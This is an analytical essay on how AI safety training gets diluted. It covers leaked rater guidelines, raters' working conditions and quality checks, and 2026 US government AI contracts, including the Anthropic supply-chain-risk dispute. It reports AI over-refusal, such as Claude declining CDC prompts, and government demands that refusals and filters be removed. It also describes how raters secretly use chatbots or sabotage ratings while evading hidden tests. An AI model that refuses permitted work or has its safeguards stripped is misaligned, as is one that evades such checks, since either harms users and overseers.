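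Both sides of this dispute can cite the figure of 70 updates. At more than one a week, changes to the guidelines were plainly routine, and an edit in March 2025 needs no special explanation. The figure also means that perhaps dozens of edits, each with its own date and reason, separate the two versions Politico obtained. Some of the additions have an innocent explanation. Apple released Apple Intelligence in simplified Chinese and Indian English that same spring, and a company entering those markets would want to be careful about Taiwan and Kashmir whoever was president. This does much less to explain the removal of "systemic racism". A political motive is plausible there, but the only evidence for it is the timing, and nobody has published an email explaining the deletion.

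### Stricter rules at OpenAI

A leak in 2026 shows a client asking for stricter answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal OpenAI documents for contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The raters look in particular for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and for replies in which the chatbot presents itself as human.

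Neither fault has much to do with refusing requests. A sycophantic model may never explain how to build a weapon and still tell a delusional person that the delusion makes sense. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of the leak, reports that several lawsuits link the excessive compliance of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to users' suicides. The harm had become expensive for the client, which then paid for training against it, as Tsoy's model would predict.

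However, the inference has the same weakness as Politico's, since it relies on the order of events. OpenAI had other reasons to discourage flattery, which makes a model less useful to anyone who wants an honest opinion. There is no earlier set of these guidelines to compare, so the evidence for tightening is that OpenAI now has raters look for a fault its older model was notorious for. The documents do not identify the model being rated.

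OpenAI's projects also have strict rules about how people do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes instructions for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' ratings. Reviewers may not use AI to check ratings, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. To spot raters who use AI, they should look at the overall pattern, including repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work. They should not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because the rater would learn to hide the AI use.

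These rules are as much a part of the specification as the rules about flattery. OpenAI is paying for human judgement, and a rater who pastes each conversation into a chatbot does not provide it, however good the guidelines are. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes people who use them. Some workers evidently use them anyway, and if that makes the resulting model less safe than OpenAI intended, the cause is a delivery shortfall.

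### Rules that only one side knew about

Meta's guidelines show that safety training can be weak even when no vendor has diluted it. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document has more than 200 pages on what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots, according to the description quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). The standards allowed false medical information and "sensual" chats with children. Marketing AI Institute's *Meta’s AI Policy Just Crossed a Line* reports that such content was acceptable as long as it avoided certain language or carried a disclaimer. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

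A contractor who followed these standards perfectly would have approved a sensual conversation with a child. The vendor would have delivered everything the client specified, and a comparison with last year's standards might have shown no change. Comparing versions only shows whether a client has lowered its requirements, so it misses requirements that were low from the start.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising the guidelines. The public could not have objected to them sooner, because Meta had kept them confidential. Willison found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, since documents like this are some of the best available descriptions of how a chatbot is supposed to behave.

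Surge AI apparently gave contractors working on Claude rules that its client, Anthropic, didn't know about. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a Surge spreadsheet listing which websites contractors could use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 permitted sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. More than 50 were banned, including Reddit, the New York Times, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

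beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reproduces much of Business Insider's article, including Anthropic's reply. The company said that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement", and that it had not known of the list until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic is right, its instructions left open which sources contractors should rely on, and Surge closed the gap itself. But only one of the two parties has given an account, and it is the party that benefits if the list was the other's idea. Anthropic might also have given Surge a general instruction to avoid certain kinds of source without ever seeing the list that resulted.

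Surge's reasons are unknown. Tom's Guide suggests that the banned sites posed copyright problems, and Reddit was suing Anthropic over its data at the time. But if Surge was trying to avoid copyright problems, it did so inconsistently, because many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, a financial research firm, all told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training.

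The project documents describe work to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately, so the list is not mainly about safety. But the choice of sources affects safety wherever a safe answer depends on facts. A contract worker writing about an overdose could consult the National Institutes of Health and the New England Journal of Medicine, which is a sensible rule and better than leaving people to search Reddit. The same worker could not consult Wiley, which publishes the Cochrane Library, one of the main collections of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Most of these decisions may have been harmless or even helpful. However, the contractor that Hart and colleagues describe also makes decisions that the contract doesn't cover, and makes them in its own interest. A client that has never seen a rule can't object to it, or hand it over when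 someone asks for the complete instructions.

### From a rating to a model

Even clearly looser guidelines may have little effect on the model. Google says that raters' judgements do not directly affect its models. Apple told Politico that it trains its own models and has outside vendors evaluate them. If both statements are accurate, some of the best-known leaks concern how companies evaluate models rather than the examples that models learn from.

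Ratings used only to measure a model can still influence training. In a hypothetical example, raters check 1,000 answers and find hateful or explicit material in 40 of them, and in 30 of those 40 the user supplied it first. The violation rate is 4% under the old GlobalLogic rule and 1% under the new one, although the model hasn't changed. A manager who sees only the rate will think the problem has shrunk by three quarters, and may then order fewer safety examples on hate speech for the next model. The rule change would then have reduced safety training even though no individual rating entered the training data. Google's denial of a direct effect doesn't rule this out.

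A developer can also prevent the effect by keeping both definitions and reporting both rates, or by training on examples from another vendor whose guidelines never changed. Runtime filters might also catch repeated slurs, however raters judge them. Nobody outside these companies knows how much weight a particular set of ratings carries, and it may well vary between projects.

The leaks also don't show how common loosening is. They come from vendors that left folders open and from people willing to show documents to a reporter, and newspapers have little reason to cover an update that makes a rule on medical advice slightly stricter. TransPerfect alone received over 70 updates in a year, and the public knows only the combined result of some of them. Counting the loosenings and tightenings described here would therefore not establish a trend. Journalists may also have missed the worst cases,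 because a vendor that secures its folders and whose staff don't talk to reporters could be working from far more permissive guidelines.

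## How raters and vendors carry out the instructions

Guidelines, whether permissive or strict, affect a model only if raters apply them. Even strict guidelines may have little effect if raters lack the time or knowledge to follow them. Most research on this step describes raters' working conditions but doesn't check the finished labels, so it is better evidence of how safety training could weaken at this step than of how much it does.

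### How the client's view reaches the rater

The closest observation of vendors at work dates from before ChatGPT. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that labelled images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also conducted 24 interviews with annotators (the workers who apply the labels), managers, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. When asked to define quality, people at the vendors said in various ways that it means doing what the client expects.

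The management structure put this idea into practice. An annotator in Buenos Aires who was unsure about an image asked a reviewer. If the reviewer didn't know, the question went to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to the client. Reviewers also corrected finished labels. One reviewer recalled that on an earlier project she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that "I had been wrong all along".

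Annotators deferred to the client even without instructions on how to label the data. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in footage of a petrol station and to invent the categories themselves. The quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. The client's budget also limited checking. It would not pay for cross-checking, and the analyst wondered how to verify the counts with only one annotator per category.

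A client of an annotation company in Sofia wanted faces sorted by sex, age and ethnicity, with options such as "Chinese", "Korean" and "Latino". The annotators found this easy and raised no questions. The company's founder considered the project one of its most controversial, but doubted that her clients would spend time or money on such issues. So a team can apply a dubious rule very consistently without anyone in it feeling pressured.

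Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found a similar hierarchy in India. They interviewed 25 annotators, 10 people who run or manage annotation projects, and 12 people who use the resulting data. All three authors worked for Google, a large buyer of annotation work, though their account does not portray buyers favorably.

Companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as most annotators could meet it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65, while reviewers had to check 250 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about seven minutes to label an image and less than two to check it. Annotators also had to redo rejected work, which didn't count towards the target. Some companies skipped the training for a new project to deliver sooner and impress the client. The client probably wouldn't have known, because clients had little idea who the annotators were or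 how they were trained.

One client rejected a batch because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline didn't mention. Leaked guidelines may therefore leave out expectations that raters had to meet but that nobody wrote down until a client complained.

### From photographs to chatbot answers

The commercial relationship is fairly similar for safety ratings, since vendors also have to please the client and raters also work under reviewers and time limits. But most of the annotators in India labelled images for self-driving cars, where a reviewer can often see that a label is wrong. Deciding whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe takes much more judgement, so a client's expectations are harder to write down and a rater's own views may matter more.

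Some AI developers choose raters who already share their judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI once made agreement with its own researchers one of four criteria for selecting raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Meta tested candidate raters for Llama 2 on their understanding of its guidelines, including those on sensitive topics. Anthropic, by contrast, largely let raters for an early dataset use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

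Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much freedom raters take. They used that early Anthropic dataset and another called PKU-SafeRLHF, both of which record which of two answers a person preferred. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. When at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, raters had still chosen the unfavoured answer in 28.9% of pairs in the Anthropic data, and in 14.0% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF when judging safety. Choosing at random would give 50%.

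The raters were not given the 21 principles as instructions, so these figures don't measure disobedience. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, so the test partly measures how closely a rater's judgments match GPT-4o's.

However, a large part of the disagreement probably comes from a consistent difference between the raters' judgement and GPT-4o's, rather than from carelessness. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the Anthropic data still went against the consensus about 22% of the time, which suggests that they learned this difference. If the raters had only been making random slips, training on many choices should have averaged most of them out.

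### Time limits, training and the rule against skipping

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity, has the most detailed recent figures on working conditions. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers from 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. They found participants through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The sample also includes search raters and content moderators, so its percentages don't describe safety raters as a whole.

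Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made its performance measures completely clear. At least several times a week, about 46% received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. About 69% had to finish tasks within an estimated time, and more than half of those said the time was often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours.

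According to a former worker on the Outlier platform, workers had two hours to provoke a model into a bad answer and earned nothing if they failed. This gives them a reason to repeat tricks that have worked before, or to report a borderline answer as a bad one. Trying a difficult new attack would put their pay at risk, although the client presumably wants to know about those attacks most. This is a fairly pure case of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about, in which paying for a countable result draws effort away from everything else.

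AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that GlobalLogic, which rates answers for Google, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. One such rater fact-checked all day with five minutes per task. Another recalled the person in charge of rating projects for Google telling workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, "because we don't have this project yet". If that account is right, the pressure came from a contract that GlobalLogic had not yet won. Google may have asked only for a competitive offer, not for less careful ratings.

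Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises the Guardian's interviews with GlobalLogic workers. One rater felt pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading them. Workers at Appen and Accenture had earlier told Bloomberg much the same about the pace of rating Google's Bard, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One bad manager or vendor therefore seems unlikely to explain the complaints. But these accounts don't show how many ratings were wrong, because none of them describes a specialist rechecking the work.

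Even with enough time, a rater who doesn't know the subject has trouble judging the answer. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), GlobalLogic's raters followed a rule to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise", such as coding or maths, before the December 2024 directive against skipping. Some raters objected to the change in internal chats, and Google replied that raters also judge style and format.

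Limiting skips is reasonable because the hardest prompts may get no ratings if raters can pass over anything difficult. But the old rule let raters skip a question about chemotherapy if they could only guess at the answer. Under the new rule, Google gets a rating for every prompt but can rely on fewer of those ratings. Sending skipped prompts to a specialist would solve both problems, but it would cost more.

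### How vendors check the work

A vendor can give the same answer to several raters and compare their verdicts. Suppose each rater wrongly approves 10% of dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three raters will approve only 2.8% of those answers. But if a badly worded rule misleads them all on the same answers, the majority will still approve 10%.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that agreement among raters doesn't establish that their labels are correct. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. A bad label can come from a rater who ignored the instructions, but also from unclear instructions, an item with too little information, or a question that depends on personal values. Retraining the rater helps only in the first case. Harvey and colleagues cite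 research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay many of the annotators, although the tasks were probably unclear.

Safety raters often disagree in good faith. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared AI models as raters on a public safety dataset, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. Human raters probably disagree more. For mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts' disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores gives the client a single number but hides the choice between those philosophies.

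At the Indian companies, one reviewer generally checked every label from four or five annotators. A senior reviewer then checked a sample, and a project manager made a final check. Accuracy was usually around 98% after these three checks. They are good at removing slips, but a label counts as accurate if it meets the client's requirements, so they don't catch bad requirements.

A reviewer can also make a good rating worse. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, complained that a non-expert had marked their work down. Managers advised the worker to raise their average by doing more tasks, because handling an appeal took too much labour.

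Another method is to hide test items with known answers among the ordinary tasks. This works well for catching raters who aren't trying. A rater who chooses between two answers at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. But the method doesn't measure how raters handle kinds of tasks that the test items leave out. A Telus worker described weekly tests at a company whose training dealt only with ordinary tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw.

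The usual quality controls enforce a looser rule just as well as a strict one, because someone has to decide which answers to the test items count as correct. When GlobalLogic stopped treating a user's own slurs as a violation in April 2025, any test items on the subject would have needed new answers, and a rater who kept applying the older, stricter rule would have failed them.

The last resort is to remove the rater. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and another shared what they presented as their own termination letter.

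OpenAI's reviewers look for signs such as repetitive phrasing, which should let them catch a rater who pastes a chatbot's essay into the comment box. These signs are much less useful when the rater only clicks on the better of two answers, because the rater writes no text to examine. A rater who asks a chatbot, waits a few minutes and then clicks would be very hard to detect. This matters particularly if the rater is supposed to notice flattery and the chatbot also tends to favor it.

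A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably right if several people rate each answer. If only one person does, every sabotaged choice goes into the data. Hidden tests would expose someone who always picks the worst answer, but someone who does it one time in ten could still score 90%.

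Vendors also remove careful workers. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker, who was locked out for three months until a manager intervened, concluded that an automated system had made a mistake. Vendors often withhold the reason to avoid helping cheats, but this also prevents honest raters from learning from the punishment.

### Weak rules and weak delivery

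A rater without medical training who marks a chemotherapy answer for clarity alone is following a weak instruction, because the rule against skipping allows this. OpenAI's ban on letting a chatbot do the job is a strong instruction, but a rater can still break it. More reviewers and hidden tests could catch raters who use chatbots, but would not fix the weak instruction.

The time limits are harder to classify because a five-minute limit, like the invented hospital's halved review time, could be the client's decision or the vendor's, and raters usually don't know which. Miceli and colleagues found that the many layers made it unclear who was responsible, and that the companies didn't record who made each decision.

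The evidence includes few of the people who could answer this. The Berlin company that Miceli and colleagues visited was not a client of either vendor they studied. The 12 data users in Wang and colleagues' study ranked quality and cost as their top concerns, but we don't know what they give up when the two conflict. Recent accounts of safety raters come almost entirely from workers, who often risk their jobs by talking, while clients and vendors reply through spokespeople.

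To tell whether bad ratings come from the vendor's work or from the guidelines, a client could have specialists rate a sample of the same answers again, with the same guidelines and as much time as they need. Where the specialists' ratings differ from the vendor's, the vendor's work was probably poor, though some differences will be honest disagreement. If the guidelines require even the specialists to approve a dangerous answer, the guidelines are at fault.

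## What contracts let clients change

Raters seldom know whether the client or the vendor chose a loose rule. Contracts are better evidence of this because both parties have to agree to the wording. The best-documented contracts from 2026 involve the US government, which spent much of the year trying to remove suppliers' restrictions on the AI models it buys.

A contract term can change how the supplier trains the model, what the runtime filters block, or what the client may use the model for. A limit on permitted uses is only a promise by the client. Even if a contract bans mass surveillance, the model will still sort through a million phone records on request unless its training or a filter prevents it. A client can also get permission for every lawful use and find that the model still refuses some of them.

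### The version of Claude for government users

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains its commercial Claude model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and has users accept a usage policy.

Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a separate set of models called Claude Gov that have weaker safeguards. Software on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic never sees the scores. The usage policy let the department analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either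 ban and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that exceptions to the usual policy allowed a range of deadly functions that Anthropic forbids to other customers.

So Anthropic had already given this client filters that couldn't intervene, and many extra permissions, well before their public dispute. It is less clear whether Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. The best evidence is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The California court said this happened because the agency was using the commercial model instead of a tailored Claude Gov model, which implies that Claude Gov would have answered. But the commercial version's real-time safeguards could explain the difference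 as well as its training could. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suit the CDC's mission. A public health agency probably has good reasons to ask about things that a public chatbot should refuse, so Anthropic appears to have been correcting over-refusal.

Smaller customers have a harder time getting changes. The medical transcription company that wanted Microsoft to exempt psychiatrists from its self-harm filter had much the same problem as the CDC, but got a list of conditions instead of a tailored model.

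### Three suppliers and one demand

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Department of War to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. Taken literally, the phrase replaces the supplier's own list of forbidden uses with the limits set by law, but doesn't change how the model behaves.

On 27 February, OpenAI reached an agreement that lets the Department of War use its system for all lawful purposes. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces that part of the contract. In it, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards it runs around the model, and won't supply models without safety training. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. On this account, the department has broad permission to use the system but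 no control over its training or filters, so the system could refuse an officer's lawful request without either party breaking the contract.

However, the published clauses cover only how the AI may be used. They don't mention the safety stack, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's assurance that it can keep its filters as strict as it likes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, cautioned that the unpublished parts of the contract might undermine OpenAI's assurances (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

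The ban on autonomous weapons also depends partly on the client. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the ban might cover less if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons with a date, January 2023, but the sentence containing the ban refers to department policy without one.

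On 2 March OpenAI announced stricter terms on surveillance, with new wording against deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys commercially. This matters because, according to the legal experts in Nolan's article, agencies can lawfully buy such data from brokers and have AI systems analyse it. The deal had led to customer boycotts of ChatGPT and dissent among OpenAI's staff, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly apologised for it. The pressure for stricter terms therefore seems to have come mostly from OpenAI's other customers and its employees, though the department agreed to them.

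Google reached its own agreement in late April. Its terms are known only from a report by the news site The Information, which other outlets have quoted. 9to5Google reports that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" at the government's request. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Experts told Nolan that the language about surveillance and weapons doesn't bind the department.

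Google's reported terms with the department are the most direct public evidence of a client obtaining the right to have safeguards reduced on request. They require Google to help when the department asks for a reduction, whereas Microsoft can refuse a customer's request to turn off a filter. Bullock interprets the terms to mean that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

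It is less clear whether the term applies to Gemini's training. Filters work outside the model, and "safety settings" probably do too. If the model refuses a request because of its training, it will still refuse after a filter is changed, and Google would have to give it new instructions or fine-tune another version. It is unclear from the reported wording whether "assist in adjusting" covers that much work. A Google researcher told Nolan that the company was offering general-purpose models it had not specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. That suggests Google had not retrained Gemini for the department when it signed, although the researcher was speaking anonymously and objected to the deal.

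The department may never have used its right to ask Google for changes, or it may have asked only for the kind of change the CDC needed. Because the work is classified, outsiders are unlikely to find out soon.

Google says it shares the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's language on these uses "aspirational". Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar lawful-use terms, but the public knows even less about what those companies promised to do with their filters.

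Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

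| Supplier | Training | Runtime filters | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplies only safety-trained models, by its own account | Keeps full discretion, by its own account | All lawful purposes, with terms on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| Google | No reported term | Must help adjust them on request | Any lawful purpose, with a statement against two uses that experts consider unenforceable |
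| Anthropic, before the break | Separate government models, whose training may differ | Monitoring that cannot block anything | Wider than for the public, with two bans |

A strict contract may come with a fairly permissive model, and the reverse is possible too. Anthropic fought hardest over permitted uses, yet its government models had weaker filters than OpenAI says its own models have. OpenAI also says that other labs have reduced their guardrails for national security clients and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a competitor's claim, but the California court's description of Claude Gov gives it some support. A usage ban depends on the client's willingness to comply, while a filter also restrains an unwilling client for as long as the supplier is allowed to keep it on.

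### Safety training as a security risk

The Defense Department's case against Anthropic began with the contract and came to include how Anthropic trains Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael concluded that the company might cause its software to stop working.

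It is reasonable to worry about a model refusing to help halfway through an operation, since people may die and a commander can't easily argue with the model or replace it on the spot. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology creates this risk even if the vendor doesn't want to sabotage anything. Michael said more bluntly on CNBC in November that because the department's suppliers make weapons, a company that forbids weapons development is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. But the California court found that Anthropic had ultimately held out over only two restrictions, and neither was a general ban on weapons development.

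The facts about Claude weakened the department's case considerably. Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, and the model doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can change its behaviour only by training a new version, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic didn't object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

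The government's conduct was also inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's help under a law for companies essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Anthropic draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In May, while government lawyers defended the designation, officials were looking for ways to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

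Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had issued the designations under two different laws. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Judge Rita Lin found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function.

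The majority interpreted "manipulate" very broadly. In the court's view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, even with good intentions. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas called this a certainty, not just a risk. The lack of a back door didn't help Anthropic, because the department will need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic will train. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dispute over permitted uses therefore led to a ruling that counts trained refusals against the supplier.

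Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a company openly enforcing known restrictions. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must either accept the department's demands or risk the same label. In October, 17 former national security officials made a related argument to the court, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They said no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. A supplier that believes this could train its next model to refuse less even if no one at the department asks.

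I don't think the ruling has to work that way.

OpenAI says that it supplies only safety-trained models and controls its own filters, and the department still signed a contract with it. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. Refusals that a supplier trains into its model may therefore cause the supplier no trouble, as long as it doesn't also insist on them in the contract. But the ruling gives the department a legal argument that it could use against trained refusals.

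The threat is serious for a supplier. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Few private clients could do that much damage by leaving. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, suggests that the government could use the same reasoning against other contractors it dislikes, such as a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

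On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

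### The clause that lost its ban on refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to write a similar demand into its standard terms. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, three days after Hegseth's formal designation of Anthropic. The clause gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

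Suppose a federal agency wants a realistic ransom note for a training exercise. Under GSA's draft clause, the supplier has to change any runtime filter that blocks the request, and the clause overrides any usage policy that forbids such notes. But if the model refuses because of its training, the supplier apparently doesn't have to do anything. The agency could object that a trained refusal also comes from a discretionary policy, since somebody wrote the guidelines behind it, and ask for a simpler remedy than retraining, such as new instructions to the model. The draft didn't settle that argument, but it did make clear that GSA, even at its most aggressive, was not demanding less safety training.

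The same draft required more safety in other respects. Suppliers had to tell the government within seven days of identifying any change that materially weakened safety guardrails or behavioural constraints affecting lawful use or the quality of answers, and explain the change's purpose and how they had evaluated it. The system had to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete. The government could also run its own automated assessments of bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, without showing the supplier the tests (see "Auditing the trained model"). The government wanted fewer refusals for itself, and it also wanted a warning if the supplier loosened anything on its own initiative.

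GSA's next draft, on 17 June, dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions. Under the June draft, the government would get only commercially available features for the work described in the contract. But the rules on "unbiased AI" became stricter. Suppliers had to ensure that their systems were truthful and free of ideological dogma, whereas the March draft had only required commercial efforts to keep them so. The June draft also named the ways bias might enter, including the choice of training data and fine-tuning.

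This could have restored some of the pressure against refusals. If a model declined a politically sensitive question, the government might treat the refusal as ideological bias, and the supplier could no longer defend itself by saying it had made reasonable commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record cases where commercial models declined government questions, as evidence of the technical constraints they faced.

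The version GSA issued on 28 September was milder still, with most of the language about ideology removed. Suppliers must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk reports that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations in which a large language model is a material feature of the purchase.

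The September wording explicitly covers training, but its aim is better answers instead of fewer refusals. Answers that note when the evidence on a drug is weak are more careful, so this part of the clause is a request for stricter behaviour. The request is not very demanding, because "reasonable efforts" gives the supplier a lot of discretion, and a model can be accurate about most things while still helping someone do harm.

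GSA also kept its right to run assessments, including safety assessments, and the seven-day notice of material changes that reduce guardrails. The notice would record the date of a change, which could help anyone trying to establish dilution later. But suppliers initially decide whether a change is material, the notice goes to the government rather than the public, and it doesn't give the agency a veto.

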